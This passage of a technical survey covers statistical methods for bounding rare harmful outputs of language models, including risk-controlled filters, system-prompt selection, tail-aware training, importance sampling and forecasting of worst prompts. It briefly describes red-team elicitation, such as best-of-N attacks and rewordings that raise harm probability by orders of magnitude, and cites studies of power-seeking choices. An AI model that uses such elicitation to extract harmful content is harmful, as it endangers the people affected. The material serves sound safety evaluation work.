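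The experiment used one version of a classifier in place of human raters and another in place of the machine. It therefore tested whether the procedure could control the first version's scores by filtering on the second's, not whether people would find the released text acceptable. Human raters disagree with one another and with classifiers in ways that retraining may not reproduce.

The researchers chose the targets by measuring the CVaR that remained after removing the most toxic responses. It was about 0.36 without the worst 10 per cent and about 0.14 without the worst 20 per cent. This gave a range in which the methods would differ, but a developer needs to choose α by deciding how much harm is acceptable.

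### What the target allows

A CVaR target of 0.25 at level 0.9 allows 2.5 per cent of prompts to receive a response with a loss of 1 if all the others have zero loss. Those prompts could all be of the same kind. The guarantee covers the population of prompts as a whole, so the answer to any particular prompt may still be unsafe.

The highest level in the experiment was 0.9, which left 600 calibration prompts in the tail. A developer who cares about the worst 0.1% would have only six, so the good results for the L-statistic bound don't extend to harms that rare.

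The guarantee for this bound is also only asymptotic, although Chen and colleagues refer to finite-sample guarantees in the introduction to their preprint. Shi and colleagues warn that the guarantee might fail when the calibration set is too small.

The search works with any valid bound, so a developer with a small calibration set can use a different one. For CVaR, Gaffke's bound with a fixed cut-off c is a good choice. Only the bound at λ* has to hold, and the CVaR there is usually just above α, so the developer can choose c from a single guess at the corresponding VaR.

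Because refusals have zero loss, the procedure can meet any target by declining the hardest prompts. This is harmless if those prompts are requests for insults, but not if they come from people in a medical emergency. Giving refusals a positive loss is difficult because the search starts at a threshold where the model refuses everything. If a refusal has a loss of 0.3 and α is 0.25, the first bound already exceeds α and the search ends. The developer would have to start from another threshold, chosen without looking at the calibration data. A simpler solution is to keep the zero loss, report the refusal rate next to the risk bound, and set a separate limit on the refusal rate.

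Chen and colleagues also suggest using the procedure to make machine scores easier to interpret. For a new response, the developer would find the lowest target α at which the filter would release it, and report that α instead of the raw score. They leave the theory of this score to future work. The existing guarantee covers a single target chosen in advance, so it doesn't automatically apply to one chosen to fit each response.

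### Choosing a system prompt

Zollo and colleagues had already used such bounds in 2023 to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every user's request. Their method, Prompt Risk Control, calculates an upper bound on the risk under each candidate prompt and returns the prompts whose bounds are at most α. The developer can then choose the most helpful of these, using the same data. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a model the developer can access only through a company's interface.

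System prompts, unlike thresholds, have no natural order. If 20 prompts are all slightly too risky and each has its own 95 per cent bound, at least one will pass about 64 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. Zollo and colleagues' guarantee covers all the returned prompts together, so each bound needs a smaller δ, such as 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The developer could instead fix an order in advance and stop at the first failure, but then one bad prompt near the start would exclude all the good ones after it.

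Their main experiment compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11.3 billion parameters. They generated replies to 3,500 queries from a collection that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless chatbots. Detoxify scored toxicity and a reward model scored helpfulness. They required a VaR of at most 0.05 at level 0.925, with 95 per cent confidence, and checked this with a Berk–Jones bound.

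On test data, the most helpful prompt broke the limit, while the most helpful of the permitted prompts met it. The two were almost the same. Both told the model to be a helpful chatbot, but one told it to be friendly and share wisdom, and the other to be kind and spread positivity. Zollo and colleagues show the reply at the 0.925 quantile of toxicity for each. The prompt that broke the limit produced advice to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb, and the permitted prompt produced a definition of a honky-tonk bar. When they asked the model the roller coaster question under the permitted prompt, it refused.

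This is good evidence that average helpfulness can lead to a poor choice of prompt. But because the limit is on VaR, the permitted prompt may still produce replies as bad as the bomb advice. The same method can bound CVaR, which would take those replies into account.

In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues used a language model to summarize patients' medical questions and set a limit on the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally losses are distributed across the summaries. The prompt that produced the best summaries on average did not produce the most even losses. The Gini coefficient is not a distortion risk measure. It is zero when every summary is equally bad, so it can only supplement a measure of how large the losses are.

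Zollo and colleagues also extended the method to cases where the real queries differ from the scored ones. A classifier estimates how much more common each kind of query is in the new population. The method keeps each scored example with a probability proportional to that estimate, calculates a bound from the remaining examples and widens it to allow for errors in the estimates. If some queries are ten times as common in the new population, only about a tenth of the scored examples remain. The method also requires the loss for a given query to have the same distribution in both populations.

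They tested this with 40,000 scored examples from the chatbot data and 38,961 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies:

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the change in queries | 0.00078 |
| Bound that allows for it | 0.01541 |
| Value on test data | 0.00083 |

The first bound was slightly too low. The second was high enough, but it was almost nineteen times the actual value, and the two sources of error reduced its confidence level from 95 to 90 per cent. The median also gives little information about the most toxic replies, and a bound on the tail would have to rely on far fewer of the remaining examples.

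### Training against chosen quantiles

A filter or a system prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. The standard way to train a model to behave differently is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains the language model to produce responses with a high average reward. A model with a high average reward can still produce rare, disastrous responses, just as a model with a low expected loss can.

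*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets the developer specify improvements at any quantile of the reward, for several kinds of reward at once. The method enforces these goals by adding terms to the reward used in ordinary RLHF.

A developer can build a quantile goal into a reward because the goal is equivalent to a limit on an average. The 0.05 quantile of reward is at least c if no more than 5 per cent of responses have a reward below c. That share is the average of a score that is 1 for responses below c and 0 for the rest. In principle, the developer can therefore subtract a penalty from the reward of every response below c and increase the penalty until the share is no more than 5 per cent.

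In experiments on conversation and code generation, Wang, Du and colleagues report significantly better quality in the targeted tails with no loss of overall performance. Like VaR, a goal at one quantile does not limit how bad the responses beyond that quantile can be. Goals at several quantiles reduce the problem but still leave the most extreme responses unrestricted.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) set a stronger requirement. They aim to make every quantile of the trained model's loss, which they call cost, no higher than the same quantile for a reference model. If training achieves this, every distortion risk measure is no higher either, because the weights on the quantiles are never negative. The developer can focus training on the tail by giving its quantiles more weight.

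In practice, Chittepu and colleagues relax the requirement. Their training constraint sets a minimum for the quantiles' total improvement over the reference model, but that total ignores any quantiles that get worse. Suppose the reference model always has a loss of 0.5, and the trained model has a loss of 0 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The total improvement is 0.25, which could satisfy the constraint, although CVaR at level 0.5 has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. They acknowledge that the total doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement at every quantile. In their experiments, though, the trained models gave less harmful responses than models trained with a limit on expected cost, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and remained competitive in helpfulness.

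*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control from expected loss to CVaR and includes the calibration step in training, so that the model learns to perform well after calibration. Training this way gave significantly better performance than calibrating only afterwards. The guarantee requires losses that are monotone in the threshold and exchangeable (the order of the examples carries no information).

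Ordinary training against quantiles, by contrast, gives no confidence bound for the finished model. It also depends on automatic scores from a reward model, since people can't rate every response during training. If the reward model misses a kind of harm, training may fail to reduce that harm or may make it more common. In the threshold procedure, a similar error leads to more sampling or more refusals, because human ratings still determine the threshold.

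A developer can combine all three approaches by training the model first and then using new prompts with human ratings to choose its system prompt and filter threshold. Testing 20 system prompts with 100 thresholds each gives 2,000 combinations, but the developer only has to divide δ by 20, because searching through the thresholds for each system prompt needs no correction.

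## Harms too rare to appear in the sample

When every output in a test has zero loss, the sorted-data estimate is zero however steep the weights are, but the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on the risk. To learn more, they must sample outputs differently or assume something about the shape of the tail.

### The limit after zero failures

If each output fails independently with probability q, a test of n outputs contains no failures with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. That probability is at least 5 per cent only if q is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. After zero failures in 10,000 outputs, the evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. A service that answers a million requests a day could still produce about 300 failures a day.

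When every loss is 0 or 1, a distortion risk measure equals g applied to the failure rate, so its upper limit is g(3/n). The same limit holds for graded losses between 0 and 1 if all the observed losses are zero.

| Measure | Upper limit after zero failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.0003 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.003 |
| √u | 0.017 |
| CVaR at 0.999 | 0.30 |
| CVaR at 0.9997 | 1 |

The evaluator would need about three million outputs without a failure to bring the limit for √u down to 0.001. Estimates are also imprecise when a few failures occur. With n outputs and a failure rate of q, the standard error is roughly q/√(nq), so if the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, even a million outputs give a standard error of about a third of the rate.

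### Ten thousand answers to one request

A harm can be rare because few prompts provoke it, or because the model seldom produces it in reply to any one prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of rarity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five small models trained to refuse them.

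They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so each request gets one fixed answer. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
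|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

The last column gives the share of requests that drew at least one answer judged harmful, not the share of answers that are harmful. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being included. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. The table is therefore good evidence that one answer per request is too few, but weaker evidence about how dangerous each model is.

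### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from another distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. It then corrects each draw by a weight:

weight of an output = its probability under the original model / its probability under the proposal

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the number of draws. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the proposal fails half the time and over-represents every kind of failure equally. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 500 of 1,000 draws fail, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3 per cent of that value. Direct sampling would need ten million outputs to be as precise.

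The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can, but it can still be very unreliable if the proposal makes some failures common and leaves others rare. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with probability 0.00005. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second only once in 10,000 draws, so their weights are 0.0001 and 0.5. In about 90 per cent of tests with 1,000 draws, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. If it appears once, the estimate is more than five times the true rate.

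A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed failure weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is about 1.2 when one failure of the second kind appears, which is a clear warning. When none appears, it is about 500, and the evaluator has no sign that anything is missing.

A guarantee therefore needs an upper limit on the weights of unseen failures. If a kind of failure does not appear in n samples from the proposal, its probability under the proposal is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If its weight is at most M, its probability under the original model is then below about 3M/n. This improves on direct sampling only if M is less than 1, meaning that the proposal makes every failure of that kind more likely.

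### From weights to a tail measure

Weighted draws can also estimate a distortion risk measure. The evaluator adds up the weights of all outputs with a loss above x, divides by the number of draws to estimate the exceedance probability, and applies g as before. For example, 1,000 draws from a proposal might give these results:

| Loss | Draws | Weight of each | Estimated share under the original model |
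|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 200 | 4.95 | 0.99 |

The worst 0.001 of outputs are the 0.0001 with a loss of 1, the 0.0003 with a loss of 0.8 and another 0.0006 with a loss of 0.5, so CVaR at 0.999 is 0.00064/0.001 = 0.64. The √u measure is 0.041 and the expected loss is 0.0027. An ordinary sample of 1,000 outputs would contain on average one output from this tail, and would include a loss of 1 only about a tenth of the time.

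One large weight can dominate the result. If one more draw had a loss of 0.9 and a weight of 1, it would have a share of about 0.001, which would fill almost the whole tail and raise CVaR from 0.64 to 0.91.

The proposal also has to cover all the losses that affect the measure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) drew samples aimed at highly toxic stories, then reused them to estimate how often a small model wrote stories above a lower threshold. The method of Angell and colleagues had an error of 3 per cent for the original threshold, but its estimate was 58 per cent too low for the widest definition of toxicity. CVaR and √u depend on mild losses as well as extreme ones, so an evaluator who aims the proposal only at the worst outputs may get too low a value.

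### How many samples it saves

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with direct estimates based on 10,000 answers per request. The importance sampling estimates generally agreed with the direct ones and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples could be enough. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

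Estimates that took less computation made it practical to test many versions of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more provocative. Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst paraphrase. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, each sampled 100 times, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the originals and 61 per cent of the worst paraphrases.

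The comparison doesn't cover the rarest harms, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Those requests could have harm probabilities of up to 0.0003. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and 10,000 direct samples are too few to check them. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

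Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, got much worse results when they ran this one on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. For requests about illegal goods, where direct sampling gave a harm probability of 0.0025, the average estimate was 129 per cent too high and the effective sample size was 1. However, the proposal model they sampled from produced harmful answers about as rarely as the original model did. For disinformation, for example, the rates were 2.3 per cent for the proposal and 2.6 per cent for the original. Importance sampling can't greatly reduce the number of samples needed with such a proposal, so the poor results may reflect a bad choice of proposal more than a weakness of the method.

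Their own method draws only from the original model. At intervals it groups the unfinished answers, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights to keep each group's total the same. On the illegal-goods requests its error was 26 per cent. In a harder test, with a harm probability of about 1 in 80,000, its best version was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Judging by the spread of the estimates in that test, their version of Angell and colleagues' method needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling. A 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples is therefore possible, but an evaluator can't assume it for a new model or harm.

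### Reaching the tail in stages

Sequential Monte Carlo estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. The probability that a loss exceeds a high threshold equals the probability that it exceeds a lower threshold, times the probability that it exceeds the high threshold given that it exceeds the lower one.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea in a September 2026 study of ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By "severe" behaviour they mean wasted computation, either a response of at least 20,000 tokens or one that repeats itself almost completely. The study didn't measure harmful content. Its method has four steps:

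1. Generate 1,000 prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model to turn the numbers into strings of 40 tokens.
2. Rank the responses by severity and keep the worst tenth. The mildest response in that tenth sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind the surviving prompts, in a way that respects how common each prompt was originally. Accept a change only if the new response still meets the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 samples again.
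4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target.

The estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed stages, multiplied by the share of the final group that reaches the target. For repetition in Qwen3-14B, three stages were completed and the final share was 0.41, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.41 = 0.00041. This took 3,700 responses. Directly sampling the same number would have found only one or two that reached the target.

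The successive thresholds also estimate VaR at levels 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The average severity of the samples beyond each threshold would estimate CVaR at the same level, but Eshra and colleagues don't report it.

With prompts from the same surrogate, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens varied enormously:

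| Model | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.0093 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0003 |

In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole budget, so the user would have received no text. Claude's figure is low partly because its provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts.

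Real users rarely send random strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Changing the surrogate reduced the estimated probability of repetition in Qwen3.8-27B from 0.050 to 0.0009. In four configurations where they also sampled directly, the average estimate from five runs fell within the 95 per cent interval of the direct estimate, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

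The stages work only if milder losses lead towards severe ones. A response of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but if a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains an exact password, a nearly correct password doesn't raise the loss. Refusals cause a similar problem, because if more than nine tenths of responses have zero loss, the first threshold is zero and every response meets it.

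Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a particular token would be a small model's first choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that made the token the first choice, and so returned zero. A staged search over the model's internal activations returned zero less often, but its accuracy depended on a fitted approximation of the activations' distribution. An estimate of zero from either method doesn't prove that the harm is impossible.

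### Extrapolating beyond the largest loss

Extreme value theory takes a different approach, which is to fit a curve to the largest observed losses and extend it. *TailBooster* (2026) credits the threshold version to Pickands (1975) and to Balkema and de Haan (1974). For many distributions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

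Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, losses have a finite maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of the loss, x^(−a) with a = 1/ξ, as *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) explains.

Let s be the share of outputs with losses above u. VaR at a level β above 1 − s is the loss that a share 1 − β exceeds, so setting s times the formula equal to 1 − β gives

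VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × (((1 − β)/s)^(−ξ) − 1)

Losses beyond VaR follow the same kind of distribution, with scale σ + ξ(VaR − u). Their average distance beyond VaR is that scale divided by 1 − ξ, and therefore

CVaR = VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − u)) / (1 − ξ)

The average distance is the area under the curve (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), which is finite only if ξ is below 1. At ξ = 1, the curve falls like 1/y, too slowly for the area under it to be finite. VaR remains finite, but the average loss beyond it is infinite.

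Suppose the loss is the cost of an error in thousands of dollars, and 1 per cent of outputs cost more than u = 1. With σ = 1, the results at level 0.9999 are:

| Shape ξ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 168 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 701 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite |

The shape ξ is hard to estimate because, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out, only a small part of the sample informs the fit. With k losses above the threshold, the usual standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. Here, a test of 10,000 outputs has 100 such losses, so an estimate of ξ = 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even with σ fixed, CVaR could range from about 12 to 250. Lowering u would bring in more losses, but the approximation may be worse at a lower threshold.

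On a severity scale from 0 to 1, the true ξ can't be positive and CVaR can't exceed 1. A fit that gives a CVaR above 1 has extended the curve past the end of the scale.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from prompts that had not yet produced a failure. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model responds with a given behaviour, so even a prompt the model nearly always refuses has a useful score. They then forecast the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is VaR at level 1 − 1/n with the score as the loss.

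They transformed each probability p to −log(−log p), assumed that the transformed scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0) instead of fitting ξ, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. As a result, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for one prompt in 10,000 and about 0.017 for one in 100,000.

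To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000, testing two Claude models and their base versions. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate.

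| Result | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The first column shows the method of Jones and colleagues, and the second fits a normal distribution to all the transformed scores. Their method came within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72 per cent of forecasts. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method therefore occasionally makes very large errors, and Jones and colleagues note that it gives no measure of uncertainty.

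They also ran a smaller test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's sampled answers contained a keyword indicating useful instructions. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. In a separate test of misaligned choices, such as seeking power, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecast.

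### When the forecast fails

All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and the deployments were at most a few thousand times as large as the evaluations. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast: that the transformed scores keep following a straight line far beyond the observed ones, and that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in deployment. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

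The more dangerous problem is that a sample can miss a whole kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is of a kind that almost always produces harm. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has only a 2 per cent chance of including one, but a deployment with a million prompts will include about twenty. The scores of the other prompts can fit a straight line perfectly and still contain no information about that kind.

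Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction with real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across a set of prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 evaluation prompts to 2,050 deployment prompts was too low by a factor of about 60. That is only about an eightfold increase in prompts, so extreme extrapolation doesn't explain the error.

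Their remedy is to train the model so that the line predicts the model's worst scores more accurately. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. But the training set has to contain the rare kinds of prompt that a small evaluation would miss.

Because the forecast can be too low, an evaluator should investigate when it is high but should not stop testing just because it is low. After a test without failures, the 3/n limit is safer to rely on, since it requires only that the test outputs are independent draws from the deployment distribution and that the judge recognises a failure.

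## Errors in scores, prompts and sampling

A confidence bound allows for chance differences between a sample of outputs and the population it came from. It assumes that the scores are right, that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the outputs are independent. Scoring more outputs tightens the bound but does not correct the error if any of these assumptions is false.

### False alarms in the tail

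Suppose 0.1 per cent of a model's outputs are harmful, and a judge catches them all but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a test of 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 100 harmful outputs and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged outputs are harmful. If every flagged output has a loss of 1, the measured tail mostly reflects the judge's mistakes:

| Measure | From the judge's scores | True value |
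|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |
| √u | 0.105 | 0.032 |

False alarms also distort comparisons between models. A second model with twice as many harmful outputs would have a flag rate of 1.20 per cent, compared with 1.10 per cent for the first. If the judge flagged only 0.8 per cent of the second model's harmless outputs, perhaps because of their style, its flag rate would be 1.00 per cent and it would look safer than the first.

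False alarms can be very common when people deliberately attack a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open-weight models and used an automatic judge to pick out the responses that seemed harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and found only 1,437 (22 per cent) harmful. (The paper gives this share as 78 per cent because it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

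The labelled responses were unusually hard cases because the first judge had flagged all of them, which left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. The sample also left out any harmful responses that the first judge missed, so the study can't measure how often it missed them.

Attacks that make many attempts give the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. One of the five, best-of-N, used up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. The threshold procedure of Chen and colleagues records the worst score among many candidates, so if an automatic judge replaced the human raters, false alarms would make the filter too strict.

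Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about some kinds of request and still contradicted the human labels. Keeping only the 41 kinds of request that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70 per cent. This subset may be useful for comparing attacks, but a tail measured on it leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

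### Harms that the judge misses

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of a safety method for audio-language models, compared an automatic judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. The paper concludes that its reported attack rates are upper bounds, but a tail measure based on the same judge might not be, because the three missed responses could be among the worst in the sample.

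The balance of errors also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. If a judge assigns a loss of zero to ruinous financial advice, that advice will be missing from the tail whatever weights are chosen.

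A judge can also detect a harm but score its severity incorrectly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing judges on cases with known errors, from minor to life-threatening. These tests are particularly relevant to CVaR, which depends on the size of the losses in the tail.

### Correcting the scores

If a judge flags a share t of harmful outputs and a share f of harmless ones, and a share q of all outputs is harmful, then

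flag rate = t × q + f × (1 − q), and so q = (flag rate − f) / (t − f)

In the example, (0.01099 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) gives the correct value, 0.001. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimate and provides a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output.

For rare harms, the correction requires a very accurate value of f. If the evaluator believes that f is 1.05 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, the corrected harm rate falls by half. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million human labels on harmless outputs.

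It is usually more practical for people to rescore part of the sample, with known probabilities of selection:

1. Group the outputs by the judge's score and choose what share of each group people will rescore. The share can be 100 per cent for the highest scores, but it must be above zero for every group.
2. Select outputs at random at those rates, and have people score them without seeing the judge's score.
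3. Give each human score a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection. Estimate the exceedance probabilities from these weights and apply g, as in importance sampling.

Suppose people rescore all 1,099 flagged outputs and 1,000 of the 98,901 others. They find 100 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and none among the 1,000, so the estimated harm rate is 0.1 per cent. But finding no harm in 1,000 outputs shows only that the harm rate among the unflagged outputs is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The total could therefore be as high as 0.4 per cent. Reducing the allowance for missed harms to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 human scores. The evaluator can reduce this number somewhat by sampling more heavily from outputs with intermediate scores, where misses are more likely.

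Rescoring only the flagged outputs removes false alarms but doesn't find harms the judge missed, so the result will be too low if the judge missed any.

Human raters make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 of its outside labels and agreed with 95 per cent of them. If raters wrongly called 5 per cent of the 999 false alarms harmful, they would add about 50 false cases to the 100 real ones. A second independent rating of every output that the first rater calls harmful would remove most of these false cases.

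### Prompts that differ from deployment

Test prompts often come from a benchmark, and real users may ask for other things. CVaR covers limited changes in the mix of prompts through its worst-case reading, but an evaluator who knows the real mix can correct for it directly. Each output gets the weight

share of its kind of prompt in deployment / share of that kind in the test

The evaluator then applies g to the weighted shares, as before.

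Suppose four of the ten outputs in the running example answered medical questions and had losses of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Medical questions make up 40 per cent of the test but only 10 per cent of real use. Each medical output then has 2.5 per cent of the total weight, and each of the other six has 15 per cent. Expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The worst fifth now consists of the two highest medical losses and the loss of 0.4, so CVaR at 0.8 is

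(0.025 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.49

instead of 0.75.

Reweighting can't account for kinds of prompt that are missing from the test, and it assumes that losses within each kind have the same distribution in the test and in deployment. That assumption fails if the benchmark's medical questions are clearly written exam questions and the real ones come from frightened people who leave out relevant facts. A finer classification may help, but it leaves fewer outputs of each kind.

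Large weights also make the estimate less precise. If one kind of prompt accounts for 10 of 1,000 test outputs but 20 per cent of real use, those ten outputs have a fifth of the total weight, and CVaR at 0.9 may depend on only five of them. An evaluator who expects such a difference should test more prompts of that kind from the start. The real shares are usually estimates as well, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible mixes.

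When the real mix is unknown, the evaluator can calculate the highest risk among all distributions within a chosen distance of the test results. *On data-driven robust distortion risk measures for non-negative risks with partial information* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this worst case when g is concave. The formulas use the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average change in loss needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike reweighting, this method allows for losses that never occurred in the test.

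For CVaR, the worst case puts the entire change into the tail. A distance of r can therefore raise CVaR by r/(1 − β), as long as no loss exceeds the top of the scale. With r = 0.01 and β = 0.8, CVaR rises from 0.75 to 0.80. At β = 0.99, the same r could add as much as 1, so the worst case would often be the top of the scale. The evaluator can't determine r from the test scores, so the method can only show how quickly a safety claim fails as r grows.

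### Many responses to one prompt

Ten responses to one prompt give less information than one response to each of ten prompts. If each prompt has m responses, the variance of the estimate is larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. For CVaR, r refers to the amounts by which losses exceed VaR, not to the losses themselves. With 100 prompts, ten responses each and r = 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 1,000 outputs are then worth only about 180 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is less than half the correct size.

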